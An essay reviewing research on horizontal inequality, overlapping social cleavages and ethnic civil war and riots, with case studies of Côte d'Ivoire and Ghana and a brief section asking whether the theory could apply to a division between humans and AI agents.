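# Horizontal inequality, overlapping social divisions and the prospect of human-AI conflict

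## Group inequality and lines of social division

Most countries contain several ethnic or religious groups, and in most of these countries the groups live together without large-scale violence. One proposed explanation for the exceptions is horizontal inequality, which is inequality between such groups in wealth, social services, political power or cultural status. On this view, a difference of language or faith becomes dangerous when one group also holds most of the land and government posts.

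Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, argued that peaceful and even cooperative relations between ethnic groups are far more common than large-scale violence, and that journalists and scholars had given the wrong impression. Stewart (2002), in *Horizontal Inequalities*, gave as examples Tanzania, Uruguay, Costa Rica, and Finland with its large Swedish minority. Even in 2025, when Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends* for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, counted 65 active conflicts, the most since 1946, they took place in only 35 countries, fewer than a fifth of the world's states. That count also includes wars between states and civil wars that were not ethnic.

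More diverse countries do not seem to fight more, either. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) compared countries over the decades since the Second World War. After controlling for income per head, they found that countries with greater ethnic or religious diversity did not have more civil violence. Controlling for income matters because civil wars break out far more often in poor countries, so the effect of poverty could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of diversity.

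Many wars are nonetheless fought along ethnic lines. Stewart (2007), in *Horizontal inequalities and conflict*, used a standard list of major conflicts to show that the share labelled "ethnic" rose from 15 per cent in 1953 to nearly 60 per cent by 2005. Some of that rise probably reflects a change in labelling. During the Cold War, for example, intellectuals of European descent led rebellions in Guatemala and Peru in the name of class and ideology, but the great majority of the dead were indigenous. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that ethnicity is irrelevant. Ethnic difference alone does not produce violence, so some other factor must explain why it quite often turns violent.

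Fearon and Laitin's 1996 account concerns quarrels between individuals. Suppose a man from one group cheats a man from another. In some places, everyone expects the quarrel to spread quickly to both communities, and fear of that deters people from cheating. In others, the victim's group lets the matter go because it expects the cheat's own group to find and punish him. Either arrangement can keep the peace for a long time. The account explains a good deal about why small disputes stay small, but less about why whole groups in some countries come to have something to fight over.

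Stewart's theory starts from that second problem. She liked to quote the anthropologist Abner Cohen, who observed that people may joke about their neighbours' strange customs but do not fight over customs alone, and that when they do fight across ethnic lines, it is nearly always over the distribution of economic or political power. Her later review, *Horizontal Inequalities as a Cause of Conflict* (Stewart, 2010), placed her position between two older views. One holds that cultural difference is the root of conflict, and the other that culture is a cover for economic or political interests. Stewart claims that the danger arises when inequality and cultural difference coincide.

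### Inequality between individuals and inequality between groups

The usual measures of inequality summarise how spread out a country's individuals or households are, from poorest to richest, without regard to the groups they belong to. Stewart called this vertical inequality, to distinguish it from horizontal inequality, or inequality between groups.

Two countries can have the same inequality between individuals but very different inequality between groups. In an invented example, the countries of Arden and Brill each have 100 people. In both, 50 people earn 10 a year and 50 earn 30, and half the population belongs to the Hill people and half to the River people. The countries differ only in how these incomes are distributed between the two groups.

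| | Arden | Brill |
|---|---|---|
| Hill people | 25 earn 10, 25 earn 30 | 45 earn 10, 5 earn 30 |
| River people | 25 earn 10, 25 earn 30 | 5 earn 10, 45 earn 30 |
| Average income, Hill people | 20 | 12 |
| Average income, River people | 20 | 28 |
| Gini coefficient, whole country | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Gini coefficient, the most common measure of vertical inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.25 in both Arden and Brill, and any other measure based only on the list of incomes would also be the same for both, because the lists are identical. But in Brill the average River person earns more than twice what the average Hill person earns, a difference that anyone living there would probably notice within a day.

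The averages for Brill also do not show inequality within each group. Five Hill people earn 30 and five River people earn 10, so these Hill people earn three times as much as these River people. Within-group inequality gives some members of each group interests that differ from those of the group as a whole.

If people organise and fight as groups, a measure of inequality that ignores groups may miss what motivates them. *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (Selway 2017), a review of more than fifty studies of group inequality, reports that decades of work on vertical inequality and conflict had reached no consistent result before researchers turned to groups. That failure explains why so many researchers looked for another variable, but it does not prove that horizontal inequality is the right one.

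### Cleavages that coincide and cleavages that cross

Hill and River are the two sides of what political scientists call a cleavage. *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures* (Selway 2011) borrows a definition of a cleavage as a division of individuals, groups or organisations between whom conflict may arise. A cleavage can therefore exist even if the two sides never fight. It can be based on something people are born into, such as race, caste or mother tongue, or on something closer to an attitude, such as ideology. Not every difference is a cleavage. Stewart gives membership of an evening class as an example of an identity too slight and short-lived to matter.

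Most scholars in this field follow the political scientist Donald Horowitz in using "ethnic" broadly, for any group identity that people acquire at birth, including religion, tribe and caste as well as race and language. By this definition, the divisions between Protestants and Catholics in Northern Ireland and between Sunni and Shia in Iraq are ethnic.

Every society has several cleavages at once, and how they overlap matters a great deal. Cleavages that coincide are reinforcing. In Sri Lanka, for example, most Sinhalese are Buddhist and most Tamils are Hindu, so people can guess a person's religion fairly confidently from their ethnic community. Other cleavages are cross-cutting. India's Muslims differ in religion from their Hindu neighbours, but the two groups share the regional language in almost every Indian state, as Gubler, Selway and Varshney (2016) point out in *Crosscutting cleavages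 and ethno-communal violence*. A Muslim and a Hindu in Tamil Nadu are thus divided by religion but not by language. In the pure case of cross-cutting cleavages, knowing a person's group on one does not help predict their group on the other.

Social divisions can reinforce each other more in some parts of a country than in others. Gubler and colleagues cite Varshney's finding that, in India, demands for secession were strong only in states where ethnicity, religion and region all coincide, such as Nagaland and Mizoram in the far north-east.

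Fractionalisation, the standard index of diversity, is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. Selway objects that it measures one cleavage at a time. A country where two ethnic groups also differ in religion, region and class can get the same score as a country where two ethnic groups of the same sizes share all three. So a study that finds no link between diversity and civil war may have counted the groups correctly but left out how they relate to one another.

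Income is itself a cleavage. In Brill, ethnicity and income reinforce each other, so someone who knows only that a person is a Hill person can guess that they are poor and be right nine times out of ten. The same guess would be right only half the time in Arden, where ethnicity and income cross-cut perfectly. Horowitz called a system ranked when ethnicity and class coincide, as in South Africa under apartheid or the United States under slavery, and unranked when each ethnic group spreads across all the classes, as in Switzerland or Malaysia.

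Gubler and colleagues go a step further and define horizontal inequality as a lack of cross-cutting between ethnicity and income. This is convenient, but it conflates two things that can change independently. Overlap is how reliably group membership predicts who is poor, while the gap between group averages also depends on how much poorer they are. If the richer half of Brill earned 90 instead of 30 and nothing else changed, the overlap would stay the same, since a guess that a Hill person is poor would still be right nine times out of ten. But the gap between the two group averages would grow from 16 to 64.

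Cleavages can also coincide without any inequality. Most Tamils are Hindu and most Sinhalese are Buddhist, but this does not show which community has the better jobs. Two peoples in a country could differ in language, religion and region and still be equally rich and powerful. How much danger of conflict such a country would face is not obvious. A theory that attributes conflict to overlapping cleavages would predict more danger than one that attributes it to inequality.

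The older literature emphasized overlapping divisions. Pluralist writers of the 1950s and 1960s held that divided loyalties moderate conflict, because people who oppose each other on one question may need each other's help on the next. The sociologist Lewis Coser argued in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) that in flexible societies many conflicts criss-cross and so prevent a basic split along a single axis. Goodin (1975), in *Cross-Cutting Cleavages and Social Conflict*, applied the idea to elections, arguing that a socialist party that draws votes from both Protestants and Catholics cannot take an extreme position on religion without losing some of them. Most of these writers were trying to explain stable democracy and compromise. They did not have a worked-out theory of violence, so citing them on civil war extends the idea beyond its original use.

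### Civil wars and riots

"Violence" here includes at least two different things, civil wars and ethnic riots. In a civil war, a rebel organisation fights a state. In an ethnic riot, civilians of one group attack civilians of another, choosing victims for their group membership. The state may send in police or take a side, but it need not be a party to the fight.

Sri Lanka and India illustrate the difference. Tamil rebels fought the Sri Lankan state for a separate homeland from 1983 to 2009. Hindus and Muslims in India have clashed in repeated riots, while the country's separatist insurgencies have mostly arisen in particular border regions. This fits the idea that reinforcing cleavages lead to civil war, but it is weak evidence because the two countries were chosen for their contrast.

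Civil war requires more commitment from participants than rioting does. Gubler and colleagues note that rebel leaders more or less withdraw from ordinary society, and that their recruits give up normal life for the cause. Rioting takes an afternoon or a few days. Instigators start with family, friends and neighbours, and others join once the violence has begun, some to defend themselves and some because they see an opportunity. The trigger can be a rumour of an assault or a deliberate insult, such as throwing a pig's head into a mosque. Riots are more loosely planned than wars and usually kill far fewer people.

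Civil wars and riots also differ in who starts them. According to Gubler and colleagues, minorities that see themselves as disadvantaged start nearly all civil wars, whereas members of majority, minority, rich and poor groups all start riots. If that is right, there is no strong reason to expect one explanation to cover both.

Selway's 2017 review concludes that only one finding is secure, which is that economic and political inequality between ethnic groups, measured at the national level, makes civil war more likely to break out. For riots he found no consistent pattern, even among studies of the same country. In Indonesia, for example, a study by Mancini, described in Stewart's 2010 review, found more deadly communal violence in districts with larger gaps in child mortality between groups. Gubler and colleagues studied riots between Muslims and Christians in 246 Indonesian districts from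 1997 to 2014, and found that riots were more likely and larger where ethnicity and income cross-cut, meaning that the two communities had more similar incomes. These studies do not directly contradict each other, because they measured different inequalities and somewhat different violence. But applying a result about civil wars to riots, or the reverse, requires a justification.

### The same questions for humans and AIs

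One question is whether inequality between groups makes overlapping social divisions violent, or whether the overlap causes violence by itself. Another is whether the answer would also apply to the division between humans and AI systems, along which no civil war has been fought.

The AI systems that matter most for the second question are AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions, often over many steps. Given a job, an agent might search files, write and run a program, fix the program if it fails, and send the result to somebody, with no person directing each step. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense, though the same underlying model can often do both.

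Agents run on compute, the hardware and processing time that developers use to train and operate AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. An AI system cannot run without compute, and more of it generally allows more copies to run or each copy to work for longer. This makes compute the closest counterpart to land or income in the human cases, although the comparison is loose because a farmer without land still exists.

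The human/AI line looks like an extreme case of reinforcement. Nobody can cross it, and because people own the compute and hold the legal rights, group membership almost perfectly predicts who has what. If the theory of horizontal inequality applied without adjustment, this would be a worse arrangement than Brill's. But the theory grew out of cases in which members of the poorer group could see that they were worse off and resent it, and in which somebody could persuade them to act together. That awareness and resentment can largely be assumed of Hill people, but not of AI agents. The comparison also depends on the kind of violence being considered, because an organised rebellion by a deprived minority and an attack by members of a privileged majority on a group they have come to fear would start from opposite sides of the line.

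## Frances Stewart's account of horizontal inequality

Frances Stewart, a development economist at the University of Oxford, developed her theory partly as a criticism of development policy. She objected in her 2002 paper, first given as a lecture in Finland, that governments and aid agencies counted poor individuals without asking which groups they belonged to. According to Langer's *Horizontal inequalities and violent conflict* (2004), she was already using the term "horizontal inequalities" by 2000. The 2002 paper covers economic, social and political inequality and draws on nine countries, with problems ranging from long civil wars in Uganda and Sri Lanka to coups in Fiji and high crime in Brazil.

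The idea became a research programme at the Centre for Research on Inequality, Human Security and Ethnicity (CRISE), which Stewart directed at Oxford with money from Britain's Department for International Development. CRISE worked with local scholars in West Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Stewart collected its findings in a 2008 book she edited, *Horizontal Inequalities and Conflict*, whose chapters circulated as drafts in 2007. By then the theory also included cultural status, a dimension Stewart credits to her CRISE colleagues Arnim Langer and Graham Brown. The paper *Cultural status inequalities* argues that groups mobilise partly because the state recognises some groups' customs and not others'.

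### Four dimensions

Stewart, Brown and Langer (2007), in *Major findings and conclusions on the relationship between horizontal inequalities and conflict*, define the four dimensions. Economic inequality concerns income, jobs and the ownership of assets such as land. Social inequality concerns education, health care and housing, and outcomes such as literacy and life expectancy. Political inequality concerns power at every level, from the presidency and cabinet to the civil service, the army and the police. Cultural status inequality concerns the standing of a group's language, religion and customs.

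South Africa under apartheid was extreme on the first three of these. In 1980, according to Stewart, black South Africans' income per head was 8 per cent of whites', and the state spent 14 times as much on each white student as on each black one. Whites held every cabinet post and 94 per cent of the senior civil service. Discrimination against indigenous languages in Guatemala and Peru is a clear example of inequality in cultural status.

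The inequalities that matter most vary from place to place. Stewart said in a 2010 talk that land is very unequally held in Northern Ireland but people there care much more about housing and jobs, whereas in Zimbabwe land is critical. Inequality in one dimension also increases inequality in others. In Burundi in the 1990s, for example, half of government investment went to the area around Bujumbura, the home of the Tutsi elite.

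Stewart's account assumes that groups have fairly firm boundaries. She holds that politicians, schools, newspapers and colonial officials did much to create ethnic groups, but that individuals cannot choose whichever identity suits them. A Kenyan whose parents are both Kikuyu cannot become Luo. Where people can switch groups easily, she expects inequality between the groups to matter much less, because anyone in the worse-off group can leave it. Outsiders may also impose a boundary, as the Nazis did when they classified people as Jews regardless of how those people saw themselves.

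### The hypotheses

In the introduction to the book, Stewart put forward four hypotheses:

1. Conflict is more likely where there are large political inequalities between groups, large economic ones, or both.
2. Political mobilisation is especially likely where these inequalities are consistent, meaning that the same group is worse off both politically and economically.
3. Unequal cultural status is provocative and cultural inclusion helps to keep the peace. A change in either direction may matter particularly.
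4. Mobilisation, and possibly conflict, becomes more likely when the inequalities are widening.

The hypotheses about consistency and widening gaps mainly predict mobilisation, which can be peaceful, as when a group founds a party or calls a strike. Stewart expects violence when a government ignores or represses a group's demands. South Africa fits that expectation well, since armed rebellion began in 1976 after peaceful protest had failed. It fits the hypothesis about widening gaps less well, because black income per head rose from 8 to 10 per cent of the white figure between 1980 and 1990, during the rebellion.

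The consistency hypothesis depends on the claim, put most firmly by Langer, that a group's elite cares mainly about its share of political power, while ordinary members care mainly about their material position. An organised rebellion needs both leaders and followers. Leaders supply money, planning and sometimes weapons, and they tell people whom to blame. But leaders who already sit in the cabinet have little reason to risk their posts, and excluded leaders will struggle to raise an army from people who are doing well. Unequal cultural status helps to unite leaders and followers, because an insult to their religion or language affects rich and poor members alike.

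Langer sorted countries accordingly:

| | Group's leaders share power | Group's leaders lack power |
|---|---|---|
| Small social and economic gaps | Low risk: Switzerland, modern Belgium | Medium risk: Belgium in the 1930s |
| Large social and economic gaps | Medium risk: Ghana, Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire before 1990 | High risk: Côte d'Ivoire in the 1990s, South Africa under apartheid |

In Belgium in the 1930s, French speakers held nearly all the top political and economic positions, although ordinary French and Dutch speakers had similar living standards. Reforms from the 1960s onwards gave the two communities equal representation, and there was no war. Langer assigned the risk levels in the table using his own judgement, and he already knew how each country had turned out.

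Better evidence comes from Ukoha Ukiwo's comparison of two Nigerian cities for the book. Stewart and colleagues report that some groups in Warri were worse off politically and economically, and the city had repeated violence. In Calabar, the leaders of some groups also felt excluded and tried to raise support, but their potential followers thought they were being treated well and did not respond. National laws and institutions cannot explain the difference because both cities are in the same country, but a comparison of only two cities is limited evidence.

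If leaders and followers do have these separate motives, a government can keep the peace by giving office to a few leaders while leaving their people poor. Stewart and colleagues write that co-opting the leaders of a disadvantaged minority is often enough to prevent conflict, but they do not consider this a satisfactory outcome. It also may not last, because leaders who bring their supporters no benefits invite challenges from rivals with more extreme demands.

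Stewart also lists conditions that make the same inequality more or less dangerous. She expects more violence in poor or slow-growing economies and in centralised states where the winner of an election takes everything. The groups' relative sizes matter too, because a large privileged majority can easily suppress a small deprived minority, as in northern Kenya. These conditions are plausible, but there are enough of them that almost any single country can be made to fit the theory.

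### Why the better-off group may attack first

Stewart argues that a group with more than its share may use force to keep its advantage. She says this distinguishes her theory from Ted Gurr's theory of relative deprivation, which traces rebellion to a gap between what people expect and what they think they can get. In Burundi, for example, Tutsis have attacked the poorer Hutus. Stewart attributes such attacks to the richer group's fear that it will lose its position unless it uses force.

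Her other main example is Biafra, the eastern region whose attempt to leave Nigeria led to the civil war of 1967 to 1970. The Igbo were among the country's better-educated peoples and held many senior posts until a coup in July 1966 removed them from power. Mobs then attacked Igbos living in the north, and many fled to the east, where they stood to gain a large share of the oil revenue from independence. Stewart and colleagues count Biafra as support for the consistency hypothesis because political and economic incentives both favoured secession. This stretches the hypothesis as stated in the book's introduction, under which an economically privileged but politically excluded group should be less likely to fight. Stewart gives the Kikuyu in Kenya under President Daniel arap Moi as an example of this.

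An article for FEPS, a European think tank, applies the same idea to Ukraine, describing the removal of President Yanukovych as a first move by the more privileged Ukrainian side. This is a weak example because what followed in Crimea and the east depended heavily on Russia.

Allowing either side to start the violence makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. In the theory, deprived groups react to the existing gap, while privileged groups react to a loss they expect. A narrowing gap could therefore calm deprived groups and alarm privileged ones, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that conflict is more likely when gaps widen. The two sides may also use different forms of violence. If Gubler and colleagues are right that minorities who see themselves as disadvantaged start nearly all civil wars, attacks by privileged groups should more often take the form of state repression,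 massacres or riots.

### Côte d'Ivoire

Stewart has repeatedly used Côte d'Ivoire to illustrate consistency, relying on Langer's research. The country's divisions largely reinforce one another. In the 1998 census, the two northern families of ethnic groups, the Northern Mandé and the Voltaic, made up 34 per cent of Ivorian citizens. Almost all of the Northern Mandé and nearly half of the Voltaic were Muslim, compared with only 5 per cent of the Akan, the largest southern family.

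The north was also poor. Langer (2007), in *Political inequalities*, reports that incomes per head in four northern departments ranged from about 28,000 to 50,000 CFA francs in 1974. The national average was about 68,000, and the average in Abidjan, the largest city, was about 143,000.

Even so, the country stayed mostly peaceful under Félix Houphouët-Boigny, its president from independence in 1960 until his death in 1993. He belonged to the Baoulé, an Akan people, but he distributed posts among all the main ethnic groups. After touring the north in 1974, he started a programme of public investment there, which raised spending per head from about 18,000 francs that year to a projected 29,000 in 1977. The money soon ran out when coffee and cocoa prices fell, and the gap in living standards never closed. Langer thinks the programme did more good as a gesture to the north than through the money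 it spent.

Northerners were voicing grievances before Houphouët-Boigny died. In 1992 an anonymous pamphlet, the Charter of the North, demanded fuller recognition of Islam, less regional inequality and an end to favouritism towards the Baoulé in public jobs. Alassane Ouattara, a northerner, was prime minister at the time. Many Muslims also resented the enormous Catholic basilica that Houphouët-Boigny had built at Yamoussoukro, at a reported cost of 600 million dollars.

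His successor, Henri Konan Bédié, faced a new party that drew its support from the north and soon had Ouattara as its leader. Bédié responded by promoting *Ivoirité*, or "Ivorianness". A new electoral code in 1995 required presidential candidates to have two Ivorian parents and to have lived in the country for the previous five years. This ruled out Ouattara, who had been working in Washington and whose nationality his opponents disputed. His party boycotted the election, and Langer writes that the exclusion in effect disenfranchised an important part of the northern population. *Ivoirité* also lowered the standing of northerners in general. About a quarter of the country's residents were foreigners, mostly from Burkina Faso and Mali, and many southerners came to regard northern citizens as foreigners too, because northerners shared a religion and culture with these immigrants.

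Soldiers overthrew Bédié in December 1999. The authorities barred Ouattara again in 2000, and Laurent Gbagbo won that year's election and appointed a government with almost no northerners. On 19 September 2002 rebels attacked military bases in Abidjan, Bouaké and Korhogo, and by the end of the month they held the north. Their stated grievances included the rules on who could stand for president, identity cards, land law and southern domination. An estimated 10,000 people died and an estimated one million were displaced.

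The timing supports the consistency hypothesis. The north had been poor for decades, so poverty alone cannot explain why war broke out in 2002, but the position of northern leaders and the status of northern identity had changed in the 1990s. The case also supports the hypothesis about cultural status, although the two changes came so close together that their effects are impossible to separate.

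Langer's own figures make the story less tidy. He divided northerners' share of government ministers by their share of the population, so that 1 means proportional representation:

| Government | Head of state | Northern representation |
|---|---|---|
| July 1986 | Houphouët-Boigny | 0.93 |
| October 1989 | Houphouët-Boigny | 0.55 |
| August 1998 | Bédié | 0.47 |
| January 2000 | Robert Gueï, after the coup | 0.88 |
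| January 2001 | Gbagbo | 0.21 |
| August 2002 | Gbagbo | 0.38 |

Most of the early fall in cabinet representation came while Houphouët-Boigny was still in office, and the lowest figure under Bédié was only slightly below that of 1989. This doesn't fit Stewart's statement in her 2010 talk that "total political exclusion" followed Houphouët-Boigny's death. With about 30 ministers in a government, a single appointment changes the figure by roughly 0.1, and Langer had to infer ministers' ethnicity from their names. The steep drop came under Gbagbo, and representation had recovered a little by the month before the rebellion. The ban on Ouattara was a much clearer break than any change in the cabinet figures. If political exclusion caused the war, losing the chance to compete for the presidency probably mattered more than losing a few ministries.

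Economic inequality between regions also differed from inequality between ethnic groups. In 1985 average spending per person among the Northern Mandé, one of the two main northern peoples and Ouattara's own, was close to the national average, probably because so many of them had moved south. Among the Voltaic, the other main northern people, it was about 30 per cent below the national average. Northern regions were therefore much more deprived than the Northern Mandé as a group.

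There are several other possible explanations for the war:

- The economy collapsed. Langer reports that output per head fell from 1,162 dollars in 1980 to 867 in 1990, and it was no higher in 1999.
- Migrants and locals were already fighting over land and jobs in the south.
- Competitive elections began in 1990 and gave politicians a reason to campaign against foreigners and northerners.
- Soldiers had grievances of their own. The 1999 coup started with a dispute over pay for a peacekeeping mission, and the 2002 rebellion started among troops whom Gbagbo planned to discharge.

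The last of these is the most serious rival explanation, because it accounts for the people who fired the first shots. But it is not fully separate from group inequality, since several of the officers who led the rebellion had gone into exile after Gueï purged northerners from the army. Langer treats economic decline and the new elections as changes that made existing inequalities likely to cause violence. This is reasonable, though evidence from a single country cannot show whether the inequalities were necessary.

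### Comparing peaceful and violent countries

CRISE tried to get round this problem by studying eight countries in three regions, with at least one in each region that had avoided serious national conflict:

| Region | Broadly peaceful | Serious conflict |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa | Ghana | Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria |
| Southeast Asia | Malaysia | Indonesia |
| Latin America | Bolivia | Guatemala, Peru |

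The main finding was that the peaceful countries were not much more equal economically than those that had conflicts. In Bolivia, for example, indigenous people had almost four years less schooling than other Bolivians in 2001, and their infant mortality was about 50 per cent higher. Stewart and colleagues argue that political inclusion explains why the peaceful countries avoided conflict. Bolivia and Ghana had brought members of deprived groups into government, whereas Guatemala, Peru and Indonesia had exclusionary governments before their conflicts.

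Ghana is the closest match for Côte d'Ivoire. The two neighbours have similar climates, economies and ethnic geography, and both have a poor north. In the mid-1970s, Ghana's two northern regions scored 11 and 7 per cent of the level around the capital on an index of development. Yet Langer found that nearly every government had at least some northern ministers, and from 2001 the vice-president was a northerner. Ghanaian governments also took care over symbols. Heads of state wore northern smocks as well as southern cloth on public occasions, and in 1996 the government made the Muslim festival of Eid al-Adha a public holiday.

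But the two countries are not perfectly matched. Northern peoples are only about 23 per cent of Ghana's population, they are more divided by religion, and they have fought one another, with about 2,000 casualties in 1994. Langer acknowledges that these differences made a united northern rebellion less likely whatever the government did. The distribution of cabinet posts does not fully explain the countries' different outcomes either. In 1988 northern representation in Ghana's government was 0.43, slightly lower than under Bédié, and no war followed.

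The wider comparison has the usual weaknesses of a study of a few chosen cases. The researchers knew which countries had been violent before they judged how inclusive each government had been, which could have led them to see more inclusion in the peaceful ones. The countries also differ in many other ways, including income, colonial history and the conduct of their armies, and eight cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences. In Guatemala and Indonesia, for instance, Stewart and colleagues found that brutal state responses kept rebellions going for years.

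A more basic limit is that the sample hardly varies in economic inequality. Stewart and colleagues report large social or economic gaps between groups in at least seven of the eight countries. The comparison can therefore suggest why some unequal countries stay peaceful, but it cannot show that unequal countries are more violent than equal ones. Testing that requires data on many countries, including plenty with small gaps between groups.

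## How unequal shares become grievances and organised violence

A gap in income or political office can last for decades without anyone acting on it, so even a firm statistical link between group inequality and war would need explaining. In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011) argue that inequality, an objective condition, leads to war through grievances, which exist only in the shared perceptions of group members. Members have to identify with the group, compare its position with that of other groups, feel that the difference is unjust, and then organise.

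Cederman and his co-authors drew these steps from social psychology and studies of social movements rather than from observation. Their own data cover only the first step, inequality, and the last, the onset of civil war. The steps in between need other evidence, and any of them can fail to occur.

### From a gap to a grievance

In Brill, the invented country where most Hill people earn 10 a year and most River people earn 30, a poor Hill farmer must think of himself as a Hill person, rather than mainly as a farmer or a citizen of Brill, before the inequality between the groups can become a grievance. Cederman and colleagues accept that ethnic identity matters more in some countries and periods than in others. Governments can make it matter less. Many observers credit Tanzania's long peace partly to its first president, Julius Nyerere, who worked to replace tribal loyalties with a national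 one.

The farmer must then compare Hill people with River people. Groups that claim the same scarce goods tend to become hostile to each other. The social psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner argued that mere awareness of another group can be enough to make people compete with it, even without rival claims. But the farmer may not be thinking about River people at all. If his neighbours are Hill people as poor as he is, he may feel he is doing fine.

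In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), Ted Gurr defines relative deprivation as the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they expect to get, which does not require a comparison with another group. If the farmer's income rises from 10 to 12 after a politician has promised him 20, he may be angrier than before, whatever River people earn. The theory can therefore explain unrest in places where incomes are rising but hopes are rising faster.

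A farmer who does make the comparison may still accept the result, because people often regard a lower position as deserved or as simply how things are. Cederman and colleagues argue that anger and resentment arise when a gap violates people's norms of justice and equality. They take their idea of resentment from the political scientist Roger Petersen, who describes it as the feeling of being politically dominated by a group that has no right to be on top. It grows out of everyday experience of who has the higher status. In Brill, a Hill person might notice that the police officers are all River people, or that the clerk at the land office will not speak the Hill language. A Hill person with a good income could feel this resentment as sharply as a poor one, but somebody who thinks River people are entitled to rule would not feel it.

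Richer groups can have grievances too. Horowitz observed that people in wealthy regions often believe they are subsidising poorer ones, and Cederman and colleagues cite Slovenia and Croatia, the richest parts of Yugoslavia, as wealthy regions that seceded. A richer group and a poorer group can therefore both feel wronged by the same inequality.

Cederman and colleagues say little about blame as a separate step, but someone can think a gap unfair without holding anyone responsible for it. In five studies with 34,442 participants, reported in *Shifting attributions for poverty motivates opposition to inequality and enhances egalitarianism*, Piff, Wiwad and colleagues (2020) found that people who attributed poverty to circumstances were more concerned about inequality and more in favour of reducing it. Those studies concerned poverty in general and peaceful attitudes, so they do not show what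 makes people blame another group. The review *Judgements of responsibility for inequality* (2026) distinguishes causing a gap from being at fault for it. If River merchants bought Hill land at a fair price during a drought, Hill people might agree that the sales had made them poor without thinking that the merchants had done wrong.

Whom people blame probably also affects the kind of violence that follows. Hill people who blame the government have a reason to rebel against it, while those who blame the River family next door have more reason to riot.

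### Why grievances do not usually lead to war

The oldest objection to this line of thought is that every society contains frustrated people, but wars are much rarer. David Snyder and Charles Tilly raised it against Gurr in 1972. Tilly denied that there was "any general connection between collective violence and hardship" that would let anyone forecast one from the other. He and Snyder preferred to explain violence by people's opportunities to organise. Selway adds that explaining violence by frustration becomes circular if the only evidence of strong frustration is the violence itself.

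The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler revived the objection in 2004, writing that "All societies may have groups with exaggerated grievances". Collier later said he had come to distrust rebels' talk of grievances as self-serving. That suspicion is reasonable, since a warlord who is fighting for diamonds has as much reason to talk about injustice as one with a real grievance. Laitin argued in 2007 that ethnic grievances are common but mostly latent, and that what explains violence is whatever turns them into action.

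Survey data from the Niger Delta, the oil-producing region of southern Nigeria where armed groups have fought over oil, give some support for this. *Oil and the Propensity to Armed Struggle in the Niger Delta* analyses the data and reports that grievance was widespread but not strong enough to dispose people to armed rebellion. What people stood to lose or gain by taking part appeared to matter more.

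Grievances could still matter even if they exist everywhere, because they could be necessary for many wars without being sufficient for any. The objection is right that something that is the same everywhere cannot explain why war breaks out in one place and not another. But grievances may differ a great deal in strength, and the statistical studies behind the objection could not easily detect this because they relied heavily on the Gini coefficient, which does not measure inequality between groups.

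The free-rider problem, which the economist Mancur Olson made famous, is a separate difficulty. Suppose victory in a rebellion would be worth 1,000 to every Hill person, including those who stayed at home, and one extra fighter raises the chance of victory by one in ten thousand. By joining, a man adds only 0.1 to his expected gain. The risk of being killed surely outweighs that, so he is better off letting others fight. Everyone else can make the same calculation, so nobody fights, however angry they all are.

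Cederman and colleagues give several replies. One, from Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher, is that staying at home may be no safer than fighting, because armies kill civilians and rebels punish people who refuse to cooperate. This is persuasive once a war is under way, but it explains less well how the first few hundred people come to take up arms. Another reply is that people in experiments willingly pay to punish free riders. Ethnic groups can also use networks of relatives and acquaintances to organise and to put pressure on those who hold back.

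The reply most relevant to inequality is that a shared sense of injustice itself helps to recruit people. An organiser who can point to a wrong that everyone in the group recognises has less need to pay them. *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) adds that people with a strong group identity may act on the group's behalf and make major sacrifices for it, so a calculation about what one extra fighter contributes leaves out much of what they care about. Cederman and colleagues conclude that inequality should be treated as a resource for mobilisation as well as a motive.

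This is a better reply to Olson than to Snyder and Tilly. If injustice helps rebels recruit, and injustice is common, recruitment should be fairly easy in many countries that have never had a civil war. The reply therefore needs evidence that the sense of injustice varies, and that people who feel it more strongly are more willing to use or support violence.

### Perceived and measured inequality

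In southern Tanzania, grievances grew while inequality stayed much the same. Must and Rustad (2016), in *Perceptions of Justice and Violent Mobilization*, studied riots in Mtwara and Lindi, two southern coastal areas that had seen no political unrest before and had lagged behind the rest of the country for decades. Large gas discoveries from 2010 raised hopes, and President Jakaya Kikwete said on a campaign visit that Mtwara would be "the new Dubai". People in the south expected local industries to use the gas, but the government began a 532-kilometre pipeline to take it to Dar es Salaam, and riots broke out in 2012 and 2013.

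Gurr's theory fits these events well, since the promises raised expectations that the pipeline did not meet. In June 2015 Must and Rustad surveyed 800 people in the two regions. Those who thought the government treated their region unfairly were more likely to support unrest and to have taken part in it. People who thought the region was economically worse off were also more likely to support unrest, but no more likely to have taken part. The survey came after the riots, so some of the sense of unfairness may have come from joining in or from seeing the brutal police response. Local people said that fear of more brutality was the main reason the riots did not resume.

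*Socioeconomic Inequalities and Attitudes toward Violence* (Rustad 2016) compared perceived and measured inequality in the Niger Delta and found that perceptions generally mattered more for whether people accepted the use of violence. Poorer individuals were more accepting of violence. So were members of relatively privileged groups, except in the oil areas, where members of more deprived groups were more accepting. *Which Grievances Make People Support Violence against the State?*, based on another poll in the Delta, reports that anger over the division of oil revenue and the loss of one's own livelihood to oil production both increased support for violence.

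Miodownik and Nir (2016), in *Receptivity to Violence in Ethnically Divided Societies*, analysed answers from 19,278 people in the 2005–06 round of Afrobarometer, a series of opinion surveys in African countries. They found that people's perceptions of their group's condition amplified the effect of political exclusion on acceptance of violence. These perceptions also changed how ready members of politically included groups were to dissent. Exclusion and perceived disadvantage therefore seem to work together, so a study that measures only one would miss part of the effect.

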